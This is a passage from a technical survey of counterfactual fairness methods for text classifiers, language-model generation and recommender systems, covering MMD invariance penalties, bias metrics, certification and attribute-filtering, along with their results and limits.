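To train for either condition, Veitch and colleagues use the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, which measures how far apart two distributions are. It takes a large family of smooth functions and finds the biggest difference between the two groups in the average of any of them. With the kind of function they use, it is zero only if the distributions are identical. For a feature and a label with two values each, the penalties are

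$$\text{marginal} = \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1)\big)$$

$$\text{conditional} = \sum_{y \in \{0,1\}} \text{MMD}\big(P(f(X) \mid Z=0, Y=y),\; P(f(X) \mid Z=1, Y=y)\big)$$

Training then minimizes the ordinary prediction loss plus $\lambda$ times one of these penalties, estimated on each batch of texts. MMD compares two groups of different comments, so it doesn't require counterfactuals, unlike the logit pairing penalty for toxicity classifiers, which compares two versions of the same comment. Other researchers have generated counterfactuals automatically. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, for example, Wang and Culotta (2020) replaced words such as "boring" with their antonyms and reversed the label.

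The independence condition is necessary for invariance but not sufficient, because it concerns distributions, while invariance concerns each individual text. Suppose a classifier flags half of the texts by women and half of the texts by men. These rates would be the same whether changing the author's gender would have left every verdict unchanged or flipped every one. Fawkes and Evans work through a similar two-variable example and prove that no set of independence conditions bounds the share of cases in which the output would stay the same. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge this gap and describe it as a basic limit of observational data. The gap also arises when some values of $Z$ never occur in the training data, or when $Z$ and the text have unrecorded common causes.

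Fawkes and Evans also prove that in almost all models with discrete variables, a function can be invariant only if it uses no descendant of $Z$. If every input is a descendant of $Z$, the only invariant functions are constants. Text is discrete, and its author's native language or gender could affect nearly every word. A classifier exactly invariant to such a trait might therefore have to give every text the same score.

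### Tests on reviews and sentence pairs

Veitch and colleagues tested the penalties on the language model BERT at a range of $\lambda$ values. They began with an artificial $Z$ so that they would have exact counterfactuals. In 100,000 Amazon reviews of clothing, shoes and jewelry, a coin flip decided whether common words such as "the" became "thexxxxx" or "theyyyyy". They then resampled the reviews so that the "xxxxx" ending went with a bad rating 70% of the time, which left 13,315 reviews for training. Ratings cause review texts, so the conditional penalty is the right one under the theory. Swapping the endings changed the predicted rating in 1.4% of reviews with the best conditional penalty and 2.8% with the best marginal one. Strong marginal penalties could also make the predicted probabilities stable, but only by greatly reducing accuracy.

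Next they used a natural feature, the sentiment of the review, which they measured by its star rating. One task was to predict whether readers had found a review helpful, where the text causes the label. The other was to predict whether the product was tagged "Clothing", where the product shapes the text. In both, they arranged the training data so that sentiment and label matched in only 30% of cases. They then swapped positive and negative adjectives and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed.

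In both tasks, the penalty that matched the causal direction made the predictions less sensitive to the swaps. In the clothing task, the marginal penalty made them more sensitive. Veitch and colleagues call such effects strange, but the film example suggests an explanation. A classifier can most easily call comedies and horror films positive equally often by detecting the genre and adjusting the score for it, so the wrong penalty can lead it to use the feature it is supposed to ignore.

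The matching penalty also helped when the test data differed from the training data. Without a penalty, accuracy fell steeply as the link between sentiment and label reversed, and the helpfulness classifier did worse than random guessing once sentiment and label matched in 80% of cases. Classifiers with the matching penalty lost much less accuracy, though they were somewhat less accurate on data that resembled the training set. This fits a theorem in the paper, which states that under certain conditions, the invariant classifier with the lowest error on the training data also has the lowest error of any invariant classifier after a shift in the non-causal link between $Y$ and $Z$.

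The last test used MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence contradicts the first, follows from it or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a label they had been given, and often used a word such as "not" for contradictions, so negation predicts the label. The conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy on the combination of label and negation where the classifier was least accurate, but slightly lowered overall accuracy. The marginal penalty brought no improvement. When the conditional penalty was too strong, the classifier gave every pair the same label, which made it invariant but useless.

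These results support the claim that the penalty has to match the causal structure, but the experiments are small and mostly use associations that the researchers built into the data. Later work on reward models fits the claim less clearly. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested both penalties on one causal graph. The conditional penalty worked better against flattery. The marginal penalty worked better against demographic discrimination in hypothetical decisions, where it cut the average score from 0.121 to 0.058, while the conditional penalty cut it to 0.084.

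In all of this work, a person has to name $Z$ and record it for each text. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates that step. A language model proposes surface patterns as small executable tests, and the software keeps those that correlate with a label in two separate samples. Another language model then edits each pattern out of some texts without changing their meaning, to test whether the classifier's prediction changes. This last step matters because the classifier may not use every pattern in the data. On MNLI, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, while RoBERTa, a closely related model, relied on six. On sentiment data, neither the correlations nor the attempts to correct for them affected the classifier. The method still depends on a judgment about relevance, which it delegates to a language model instructed to propose patterns that are not logically necessary for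 the task.

### Which group condition follows from fairness

If $Z$ is a protected attribute, $f(X) \perp Z$ is demographic parity and $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ is equalized odds. The causal structure of the data determines which of the two a counterfactually fair classifier must satisfy. Veitch and colleagues suggest that counterfactual fairness could be treated as the basic idea and the causal structure used to choose between the two conditions, but they leave open whether this would be ethically sound.

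Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, go further and give cases in which the fairness criteria are equivalent. They add a third group condition, calibration, under which the true outcome is independent of the attribute among people who get the same prediction. The three cases are:

- Measurement error, where the attribute distorts the recorded label. For example, race may affect whether the police report a crime but not whether the person committed it. Counterfactual fairness is then equivalent to demographic parity.
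- Selection on the label, where the attribute and the outcome both affect who is in the data. Sick people and wealthier people may both be more likely to have laboratory tests. The equivalent condition is equalized odds.
- Selection on predictors, where the attribute and the other inputs affect who is in the data, as when people choose a bank partly because of their finances. The equivalent condition is calibration.

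To check this, Anthis and Veitch added a simulated protected attribute to a standard income dataset and introduced each bias in turn. Their fair predictor runs an ordinary predictor twice for each person, once for each value of the attribute, and averages the results, weighted by group size. The table gives the remaining difference between the groups on each condition, where zero means the condition holds.

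| Group condition | Data with measurement error | Data selected on the label | Data selected on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | −0.0005 | 0.1321 | 0.1428 |
| Equalized odds | 0.0906 | −0.0021 | 0.0789 |
| Calibration | −0.8158 | 0.2225 | 0.0040 |

In each column, only the condition that the theory predicts is close to zero. The experiment also shows that fairness need not reduce accuracy on unbiased data. With measurement error, the fair predictor was less accurate than the ordinary one on the biased data (77.0% against 82.8%) but more accurate on unbiased data (82.0% against 80.3%).

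The equivalences assume that the association between attribute and label is purely spurious and that faithfulness holds, meaning that no causal effects cancel exactly. Faithfulness permits the step from a group condition back to counterfactual fairness, an inference that Fawkes and Evans show is invalid in general. It is also hard to accept for a classifier trained with a fairness penalty, because the penalty rewards any cancellation that makes the groups look alike.

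Rosenblatt and Witter take the same step in a different way to argue that counterfactual fairness is basically demographic parity. They start from any predictor that satisfies parity, treat its output as the person's latent variable $u$, and define a new predictor that returns $u$. Changing the attribute does not change $u$, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair within this model. They say the argument is for someone who has a predictor but no causal model, and can therefore build whatever model they like.

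Silva objects that labeling a number a latent variable does not make it a cause. An adversary with the same freedom could choose another causal model that fits the data equally well but under which the predictor is unfair.

The implication from counterfactual fairness to demographic parity is more useful because it provides a test that a predictor can fail. Rosenblatt and Witter applied this test to two of the law school models from 2017. Predictions from latent "knowledge" passed, while predictions from residuals failed (p < $10^{-14}$). Silva answers that such a failure shows a fault in the assumed causal model, not in the definition. That is correct, but the test is still worth running because it finds such faults.

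The implication holds only if nothing else links the attribute to the background factors. Kusner and colleagues placed conditions like this on it in their 2017 supplement, and *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves it for the Berkeley case only under the assumption that there is no confounding.

That requirement often fails for text. Abusive commenters choose whom to attack, and if they often choose gay people, insults will be more common in comments that mention gay people. A classifier that responded only to the insults would be invariant to the identity word but would still give those comments higher toxicity scores on average. Raters label a comment's toxicity after reading it, so the text causes the label, and the theory would seem to call for demographic parity. A parity penalty would push the classifier to miss some of the abuse. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that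 their method discards more information than it should if a common cause links $Z$ to the part of the text that $Z$ does not affect.

For other text tasks, the causal direction does not imply parity. *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters* (Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) classes review sentiment as a case where the label causes the text, so the relevant condition is equalized odds. For tasks such as identifying a writer's intent, the direction depends on whether the writer or a later annotator supplies the label. *Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) notes that one can often describe the same task in both directions, since the writer may have had the label in mind and the annotator still has to read the text. Silva's assumptions therefore suit text better than Rosenblatt and Witter's, and even the implication that both sides accept in the simplest setting holds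 for only some text tasks.

### Uninformative words and irrelevant words

Gardner and colleagues proposed in 2021 that, in language understanding, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. If so, statistics alone could identify the features that a classifier should ignore, and in a good dataset no word on its own would help predict the label.

Eisenstein tests the idea with a toy grammar that generates sentences such as "the pizza was amazing". The sentiment depends on the verb and the adjective, and never on the food. The grammar chooses a food and a sentiment together, with these probabilities:

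| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | $(1+\alpha)/4$ | $(1-\alpha)/4$ |
| Sushi | $(1-\alpha)/4$ | $(1+\alpha)/4$ |

If $\alpha$ is 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive. The word "pizza" then helps predict the label, but replacing it with "sushi" never changes the correct label. This is the classic spurious correlation, and a classifier that relies on it would do worse in a place where people prefer sushi.

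A word can also affect the label without being correlated with it. Suppose that half of the positive sentences have the form "was delicious" and half "wasn't disappointing", while half of the negative ones have the form "was disappointing" and half "wasn't delicious". "Delicious" is then equally common in positive and negative sentences, so the word alone doesn't help predict the sentiment. Yet replacing it with "disappointing" reverses the sentiment of every sentence that contains it. A classifier that ignored "delicious" because of its zero correlation would be ignoring one of the two things that determine the sentiment, the other being negation.

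So neither property implies the other. Words are uninformative only when the grammar's probabilities balance exactly, which becomes rarer as the grammar grows. Eisenstein concludes that defining a spurious correlation meaningfully requires knowledge of the task. "Pizza" is irrelevant in the toy grammar only because its author decided that food has no effect on sentiment.

### Who decides that a feature is irrelevant

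Veitch and colleagues also leave it to the analyst to judge, before applying the invariance method, whether a dependence on $Z$ is spurious in the given application. If the analyst is wrong, invariance can make predictions worse, because an invariant classifier ignores $X_{Y \wedge Z}$ even where that part of the text would improve predictions in every setting. In their extreme example, a text contains a certain mark only when $Y$ and $Z$ are both 1. The mark proves that $Y$ is 1, but a classifier invariant to $Z$ must disregard it and give every text the same output. Silva similarly argues that counterfactual fairness takes the list of protected attributes as given, and that drawing up the list is a value judgment no automated procedure should make.

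Developers who personalize responses dispute this judgment. When someone asks what color a football is, a developer who treats nationality as irrelevant will want the same answer for British and American spelling. One who personalizes will say that nationality affects which answer is correct, which places the spelling in $X_{Y \wedge Z}$. The independence conditions and the penalties cannot settle this disagreement, since both take $Z$ as given. Whether the same attribute is relevant can also vary by question, so Demir and colleagues individually labeled about 2,500 prompt pairs by whether the demographic information changes what a correct response requires.

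## Comparing generated text across swapped names and countries

A toxicity classifier gives a comment the same score every time, so if the score changes after a word swap, the swap caused the change. A text generator usually picks each token at random from the likely candidates, so the same prompt can produce a cheerful paragraph on one run and a gloomy one on the next. If a model writes different stories about John and Jane, the difference may come from this randomness rather than from the names. An auditor therefore needs many outputs for each version of the prompt, and also has to choose which property of the text to compare.

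Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Sentiment Bias in Language Models via Counterfactual Evaluation*, compared texts by sentiment, or how positive or negative they sound on a scale from 0 to 1. They had GPT-2 write 1,000 continuations of "My friend is a baker, and we" and another 1,000 with "accountant" in place of "baker". The continuations about bakers tended to be more positive.

### The distance between two sets of scores

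Let $S(x)$ be the sentiment score of a random continuation of the prompt $x$, and let $\tilde{x}$ be the prompt with the occupation swapped. Pick a threshold $\tau$ and count a continuation as positive if it scores above $\tau$. The difference between the two prompts' shares of positive continuations is then a departure from demographic parity. Since no threshold is special, Huang and colleagues average the difference over all of them:

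$$W_1 = \int_0^1 \big|P(S(x) > \tau) - P(S(\tilde{x}) > \tau)\big| \, d\tau$$

This is the Wasserstein-1 distance, the smallest average amount the scores must move to turn one distribution into the other.

Suppose that four continuations about bakers score 0.2, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and four about accountants score 0.1, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8. At a threshold of 0.5, three of the baker texts and two of the accountant texts are positive, a difference of 0.25. At 0.65 the difference is zero. The average difference over all thresholds can be found by sorting both lists and pairing the scores in order. The pairs differ by 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, so the distance is their mean, 0.1.

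Comparing average scores would give the same answer here, but it can miss large differences. If one prompt always led to neutral text scoring 0.5, and the other to an even mix of 0s and 1s, the averages would match but the distance would be 0.5.

The distance between the real baker and accountant texts was 0.13, which is much too large to be noise. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, chance alone produces a distance of about 0.014 between two batches of 1,000 texts from the same prompt, and about 0.06 between batches of 50.

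For the full test, Huang and colleagues wrote ten templates for each attribute, such as "People from [country] are", and filled them with ten countries, 29 occupations or 34 first names. They generated 290,000 sentences for the occupations alone. The main metric averages the distance over all templates and pairs of values. Because sentiment classifiers can be biased themselves, the researchers used three of them. One only counted positive and negative words, so it was less accurate but had no learned associations about countries or jobs.

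The distances between countries are larger than they would be for a typical pair, because Huang and colleagues picked countries for which their model tended to write the most positive or most negative text, including Syria, Iraq, Denmark and Iceland. One template begins "I saw news about [country] today, and". It would be reasonable for a model trained on news from the 2010s to continue that sentence more grimly for Syria than for Denmark, but the metric counts the whole difference as bias.

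### Two penalties and what they cost

To reduce these distances, Huang and colleagues trained two language models of their own, one on about 14.6 million news articles and a smaller one on Wikipedia, then continued the training with an added penalty. Generating thousands of continuations for each training passage would have been far too slow, so they computed the penalty from the numbers in the model's layers after it has processed the text so far. What the model writes next depends on these numbers, so if they are similar for "baker" and "accountant", the continuations will be similar too.

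Let $h(x)$ be these numbers for a passage that ends in a listed word, and $h(\tilde{x})$ the numbers after a swap. With the embedding penalty, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{LM}(x) + \lambda \, d\big(h(x), h(\tilde{x})\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{LM}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token and $d$ is a distance between the two lists of numbers. This pushes the model to ignore which occupation the passage mentions. The sentiment penalty is narrower. It feeds both lists into a small sentiment classifier $f$ and uses $d(f(h(x)), f(h(\tilde{x})))$, so the model can in principle keep any difference between bakers and accountants that has no bearing on sentiment.

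Both penalties reduced the distances, and a larger $\lambda$ usually reduced them further. The table shows the side effects for occupations in the news model. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. A continuation counts as related if a separate program rates it close enough in meaning to the prompt.

| Training | Perplexity | Continuations related to the prompt | Continuations that mention the occupation |
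|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 17.9 | 17.9% | 9.9% |
| Embedding penalty, λ = 1 | 17.6 | 12.8% | 5.6% |
| Embedding penalty, λ = 100 | 18.5 | 5.9% | 1.8% |
| Sentiment penalty, λ = 10 | 17.6 | 14.5% | 6.4% |
| Sentiment penalty, λ = 1000 | 17.9 | 8.4% | 2.4% |

The penalties barely changed fluency, but the strong ones cut the share of text related to the prompt by half or more. With an embedding penalty of $\lambda = 1000$, the model continued prompts about a new job as a sheriff and as a designer with nearly the same nonsense, about "a hiring and replication at the SureStart", which is close to ideal by the fairness metric. The sentiment penalty kept more text on topic at the same level of fairness. For countries, a mild sentiment penalty lowered the related share only from 33.9% to 33.7%.

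Human raters confirmed part of the improvement. For each of a few prompts, they scored 50 continuations from the original model and 50 from the model with the sentiment penalty. The distance between the scores for "Libya is" and "Iceland is" fell from 0.291 to 0.155 with the penalty. The distance between the scores for designers and accountants fell from 0.333 to 0.056, and a distance of 0.056 is roughly what chance would produce with batches of 50.

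### How much difference is normal

*FairPair* (Dwivedi-Yu, Dwivedi and Schick, 2024) uses a metric that accounts for random variation in generated text. It compares continuations of prompts such as "John is a man, working as a doctor" with continuations of the same prompts about Jane. The John texts are rewritten to be about Jane before scoring, because the identity words themselves can affect the scores from tools such as toxicity classifiers.

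Let $B$ be the average difference between a rewritten John text and a Jane text, and let $V_{John}$ and $V_{Jane}$ be the average differences between two texts from the same prompt. The metric is

$$F = \frac{B^2}{V_{John} \, V_{Jane}}$$

A value of $F$ near 1 means that swapping the names changes the text no more than running the same prompt again. Of six models, all but GPT-2 showed larger differences than that. The John texts had more about finance and technology, and the Jane texts had more about family and hobbies. Larger models had smaller differences between names, but their values of $F$ were higher because their outputs varied less from run to run.

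Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues measured difference by sentiment or by word overlap, and neither measures the content of advice. Suppose a model tells John "You should take the job" and Jane "You should not take the job". The sentences share five of their six distinct words, so the difference by word overlap is 1/6. "See a doctor today" and "Get medical help now" share no words, so the difference is 1, the maximum, although the advice is the same. Sentiment can also miss differences in advice, since a model could tell John to ask for a raise and Jane to be grateful for her salary in an equally positive tone. Demir and colleagues also object that these measures do not separate harmless rewording from differences of substance.

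Models also react to small changes in wording that have nothing to do with identity, and repeated sampling does not capture this second kind of noise. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence, it changed 14.1%. They then reanalyzed an earlier study of medical triage, using two Llama models and edits to the patient's gender or writing style. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the edit had a larger effect than rerunning the same prompt. In 12 of those 14, the effect was not distinguishable from that of a paraphrase that changed about as many words. None of the gender edits differed significantly from a paraphrase.

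These results don't show that the models are unbiased. A paraphrase can shift the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison strict, and the medical datasets were small. The same method found gender bias when Yang and colleagues asked a model whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Rewriting the biography to be about a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, though this rarely changed the final answer. Still, a count of changed outputs is hard to interpret without a matching count for harmless edits.

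Templates can also introduce distortions. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) found in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models* that models misread positive or neutral sentences as negative more often when they were about White people than when they were about most other groups. They suspect the cause is unfamiliar phrasing, since American writers often mention that a president is Black but seldom write "White president". Swapping first names avoids such odd phrases, but some names are much more common than others.

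### Bounding the probability of a biased response

A benchmark covers only the prompts in it. *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a distribution of prompts, samples from it, and computes a range for the probability of an unbiased response over the whole distribution. The paper calls the result a certificate.

Each draw is a set of prompts $P_1, \ldots, P_s$ that differ only in the group they mention. The model $L$ answers each prompt separately, and a bias detector $D$ examines the answers together and returns 0 if it finds no bias. The certificate bounds

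$$P_{\mathcal{P} \sim \Delta}\big[D(L(P_1), \ldots, L(P_s)) = 0\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the distribution of prompt sets $\mathcal{P}$. The definition excludes prompts for which the attribute matters to the answer. Chaudhary and colleagues give the example of someone asking how to prepare for becoming a parent, where a man and a woman could reasonably get different advice.

Each certificate uses 50 randomly drawn sets and the Clopper-Pearson method, which gives the range of probabilities compatible with the observed count at 95% confidence. If all 50 sets are free of bias, the upper bound is 1 and the lower bound is the $p$ that solves $p^{50} = 0.025$, which is about 0.93. This is the highest lower bound any model can get with 50 draws. A lower bound of 0.99 would require almost 370 draws, all free of bias.

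The experiments used 250 pairs of prompts about gender and 48 about race, with nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each certificate kept the question fixed and varied only a prefix, which was either random tokens or a jailbreak, meaning text meant to defeat the model's safety training. The guarantee therefore covers one question under many prefixes, not the range of questions users ask. With random prefixes, every model's average bounds on the gender prompts were at or very near the best possible. With jailbreak prefixes, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's bounds stayed between 0.92 and 1.0, while Mistral-7B's fell to between 0.22 and 0.42. All of these models are now old, so the numbers mostly illustrate how the method behaves.

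The main weakness is the detector. On the gender prompts it agreed with human judgments in 76% of cases, so it was wrong far more often than the narrow bounds suggest. The certificate's guarantee applies only to the detector's output. Refusals also count as unbiased, so a model can get a high score by declining to answer. A later certification framework, *Lumos* (2025), also requires that answers to such prompts not differ in meaning, and it too uses an automated judge to decide whether they do.

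### CAFFE and the rule that nothing may change

*Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) treats bias as a software bug. Its framework, CAFFE, defines a model as fair with respect to an attribute if its output stays the same for any two inputs that differ only in that attribute. Each test case specifies the purpose of the prompt, any earlier conversation, the two prompts, the model's settings and a minimum similarity between the two answers. The test fails if the answers are less similar than that minimum.

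Parziale and colleagues built their prompts from CrowS-Pairs, a dataset of 1,508 sentence pairs about stereotypes. GPT-4o mini reduced each sentence pair to a topic and two groups, such as emotional sensitivity, gay men and straight men, and the researchers corrected the results by hand. GPT-4o mini then wrote new pairs of prompts for four purposes, including asking a question and requesting a recommendation. The researchers settled on twelve prompt pairs for each topic and purpose because more added little new vocabulary. This gave 72,384 prompt pairs. They used a sample of 10,858 to choose a similarity measure.

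With a required similarity of 0.9, the share of pairs that failed depended heavily on the similarity measure. Latent semantic analysis, which compares texts by the words that tend to occur together, failed 75% of GPT-4o mini's pairs, 93% of Llama-2-7B's and 88% of Mistral-7B's. A measure based on BERT failed fewer than 10% of the same pairs for every model. Parziale and colleagues adopted latent semantic analysis because it flagged the most pairs. That is a poor reason, because it would favor a measure that failed every pair, and nobody had established which pairs were actually unfair.

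The same problem affects Parziale and colleagues' comparison of CAFFE with METAL, an earlier testing framework. CAFFE flagged 94% of Llama-2-7B's pairs on a toxicity detection task, while METAL had reported about 32%. The extra failures could be bias that METAL missed or false alarms. Parziale and colleagues also don't report how similar two answers to the same prompt are. In question answering, GPT-4o mini's paired answers had an average similarity of 0.80, so most failed, but two answers to an identical prompt might have failed too.

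A better measure of similarity would not fix the definition, because good answers about different groups can differ. One of CAFFE's examples asks how emotional sensitivity affects the lived experiences of gay men, then asks the same about straight men. A good answer about gay men might discuss stereotypes that straight men don't face, and CAFFE would count that as a defect if it made the answers too dissimilar. Chaudhary and colleagues would presumably exclude this pair, as they exclude the question about parenthood. Parziale and colleagues acknowledge that not every difference in meaning is a fairness bug, and they leave the final judgment to the human tester.

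People can judge which differences between answers amount to bias, at least within one field. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (2025) had graders review answers to paired questions, and they decided that the answers should not differ in 91% of the pairs. Most of the answers did differ in content, but the graders found bias at a rate of 26%. A rule that counted every difference in content as bias would have produced a much higher rate. Grading by hand is slow, so other evaluations have a language model compare the two answers, sometimes with a written rubric for what a good answer must contain.

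## Recommendations learned from a user's history

A recommender system chooses which films, products, job ads or posts to show each user, mostly based on what that user and similar users chose before. Because personalization is their whole purpose, recommenders make it clearest what a system would have to give up to be counterfactually fair.

### What a fair recommender has to ignore

Suppose that a protected attribute $A$ is 1 for half of a film site's users and 0 for the other half. Let $U$ be the individual part of a user's taste, with mean 0 and variance 1 and independent of $A$, and let the user's preference for romances over thrillers be

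$$T = 2A + U$$

The insurer's equation for the preference for red cars had the same form. But the insurer wanted to predict accidents, which depended only on $U$, so removing the influence of race made its predictions more accurate. The film site, however, wants to predict $T$ itself, which is partly caused by $A$.

A user with $A = 1$ and $T = 2.5$ has $U = 0.5$, and would have had a taste of 0.5 if $A$ had been 0. A counterfactually fair site has to show this user the same films in both cases, so it may respond to $U$ but not to the 2 points that came from $A$. The simplest way is to serve everyone as if $A$ were 0, so this user gets films for someone with a taste of 0.5. The predictions are then correct for users with $A = 0$ but 2 points too low for users with $A = 1$, and the average squared error is 2. The site would do equally well without personalization, by predicting the average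 taste of 1 for everybody.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, analyze a better way, the weighted average of the predictions for the actual and the counterfactual user, which Anthis and Veitch also used on their income data. Our user gets $0.5(2.5) + 0.5(0.5) = 1.5$. Every prediction is now off by 1, so the average squared error falls to 1. Zhou and colleagues prove that no counterfactually fair predictor can do better, provided that $A$ and $U$ are independent and that $U$ can be worked out from $A$ and the user's data. In general, the error that fairness adds is

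$$\sigma_A^2 \; \mathbb{E}_U\Big[\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A=1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid U, A=0]\big)^2\Big]$$

where $Y$ is whatever the system predicts and $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance of $A$. Here that is $0.25 \times 2^2 = 1$.

The fair site also treats people with identical tastes differently. A second user with $A = 0$ and $T = 2.5$ has $U = 2.5$ and gets a prediction of 3.5, while the first user gets 1.5. Both users would probably find this strange, and the site has to know their protected attribute to make these predictions.

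Fairness does not reduce accuracy when $A$ makes no difference to the target once $U$ is known, because the formula is then zero. The same can be true when the data are misleading. Anthis and Veitch prove that under some kinds of selection bias, the best fair predictor on the biased data is also the most accurate predictor for the unbiased population. If the gap of 2 existed only because of which users ended up in the data, the site would predict better by ignoring it.

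### Filtering the attribute out

Real recommenders infer users' tastes from a large table of which users chose which items. From this table, they learn a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each user and each item. The system combines a user's embedding with an item's embedding to get a score, and recommends the items with the highest scores. Even if the system isn't given a user's gender, the user's embedding can encode it, because gender affects what people choose.

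Li, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation*, call a recommender counterfactually fair if

$$P(L_{a'} = \ell \mid A = a, W = w) = P(L_{a} = \ell \mid A = a, W = w)$$

whatever the list $\ell$ and the alternative value $a'$. Here $L$ is the list that the user gets, $A$ stands for the protected attributes and $W$ for the features that they do not affect. This looks like the 2017 definition, but that one conditions on everything observed about a person, which would include the viewing history. In the new version, $W$ leaves the history out because the attribute affects it. As written, the formula therefore compares averages over all users who share the same $W$, and says little about any one of them.

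To meet the definition, Li and colleagues try to make the embeddings independent of the attribute. A small network, the filter, rewrites each embedding, and a second network, the discriminator, tries to guess the attribute from the result. They train the two against each other. The filter and the recommender minimize

$$\mathcal{L}_{Rec} - \lambda \, \mathcal{L}_{C}$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{Rec}$ is the recommendation error and $\mathcal{L}_{C}$ is the discriminator's error, while the discriminator is trained to make $\mathcal{L}_{C}$ small. A larger $\lambda$ hides the attribute better and hurts the recommendations more. With an infinite $\lambda$, the filter could give every user the same embedding, which would be perfectly fair and useless.

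Users can choose which attributes to protect. One version of the method trains a separate filter for every combination of attributes, which takes seven filters for three attributes. The other trains one filter per attribute and averages the outputs. The first version usually hid more information about the protected attributes, but the number of filters it needs grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

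Li and colleagues tested this on MovieLens-1M, a public dataset of about a million film ratings by 6,040 users, and on a small dataset of insurance purchases. After training, they checked whether a new classifier could predict each attribute from the filtered embeddings. The table shows results for one of their four recommenders on the film data, with separate filters. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier did no better than chance. The hit rate is how often a film the user chose ranked in the top five when mixed with 100 films the user had not chosen.

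| Attribute removed | AUC before filtering | AUC after filtering | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.647 |
| Gender | 0.787 | 0.535 | 0.631 |
| Age | 0.840 | 0.560 | 0.627 |
| Occupation | 0.606 | 0.526 | 0.629 |

Removing all three attributes at once gave a hit rate of 0.612. The losses are mostly small, but on the insurance data, removing gender cut one model's top-three hit rate from 0.682 to 0.628. The attributes also remained slightly predictable in most cases.

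### Recommenders built on language models

A language model can recommend films when given a list of what a user has watched and asked to predict what comes next. In *UP5*, Hua, Ge and colleagues (2023) studied P5, a model of this kind that refers to users and films by number. They first asked it for a user's gender in plain words, and its answers were no better than chance. But a classifier trained on the model's internal numbers for each user predicted gender with an AUC of 0.747, and marital status in an insurance dataset with an AUC of 0.764.

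Hua and colleagues' remedy leaves the model unchanged and adds a prefix to the input, a short series of trainable vectors that the model processes like words. They train the prefix against a discriminator, much as Li and colleagues train their filters. The shortest prefix adds only 0.08% to the model's size. A further module combines the prefixes for users who want several attributes protected.

When the prompt included the viewing history, removing gender lowered the AUC for gender to 0.542 and cut the share of correct first choices from 30.3% to 26.8%. Removing age or occupation slightly raised that share, to 31.2% and 31.7%. Fairness probably did not cause the gain, because the prefixes are also trained on the recommendation task, which could improve accuracy and hide some of the accuracy lost by removing an attribute.

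Cui, Wang and Ning (2026), in *Lightweight Fairness for LLM-Based Recommendations via Kernelized Projection and Gated Adapters*, replace the contest between networks with linear algebra. They fit a linear classifier, the probe, that predicts the attribute from the model's representation $h$ of the prompt. The probe's weights $w$ point in the direction that reveals the attribute, and projection removes that direction:

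$$h^{*} = h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w} \, w$$

If $w = (1, 0)$ and $h = (3, 1)$, the result is $(0, 1)$. The method repeats this with new probes until the attribute is hard to predict. A linear probe misses curved patterns, so the method first adds thousands of random cosine functions of $h$ to the probe's input, which is the "kernelized" part. For several attributes at once, it adds an adapter with two gates. One sets how strongly to apply each attribute's projection, and the other adds small trained corrections to recover accuracy.

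They measure what remains by the counterfactual leakage gap. For an attribute with $m$ classes, such as seven age groups, a classifier tries to separate each class from the rest, and the gap is its average distance from chance:

$$\Delta_{CL} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} |\text{AUC}_i - 0.5|$$

The results below are for a one-billion-parameter Llama model on MovieLens-1M with viewing histories. "First choice right" means the system ranked the film the user watched next above 99 others. The starting gaps were 21.9 points for gender, 19.1 for age and 12.4 for occupation.

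| Attribute removed | First choice right | Remaining gap, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.0% | see above |
| Gender | 39.7% | 0.90 |
| Age | 38.2% | 0.60 |
| Occupation | 38.6% | 1.70 |
| All three | 56.1% | 0.17 |

Cui and colleagues describe this as fairness without a loss of quality, since their accuracy is higher than UP5's published figures. But those figures come from a model about a tenth of the size, so the comparison is weak evidence of how fairness affects accuracy. The system's accuracy fell 18 points from its own starting point when it removed gender.

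Oddly, removing three attributes lowers performance by 2 points, while removing one lowers it by 18 or more. The trained corrections may explain some of this. Another possible reason is that the first gate's weights add up to one, so with three attributes it applies each projection at about a third of its strength on average. Shrinking a signal by a third does not hide it, because a classifier can scale it back up. The remaining gap of 0.17 is therefore surprising, and a stronger classifier might find more.

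### Why hiding the attribute is not enough

All three methods treat a system as fair if its representations don't reveal the attribute, but whether they appear to reveal it depends on the test. P5 appeared to reveal nothing under the plain-words test, but a better classifier detected the attribute.

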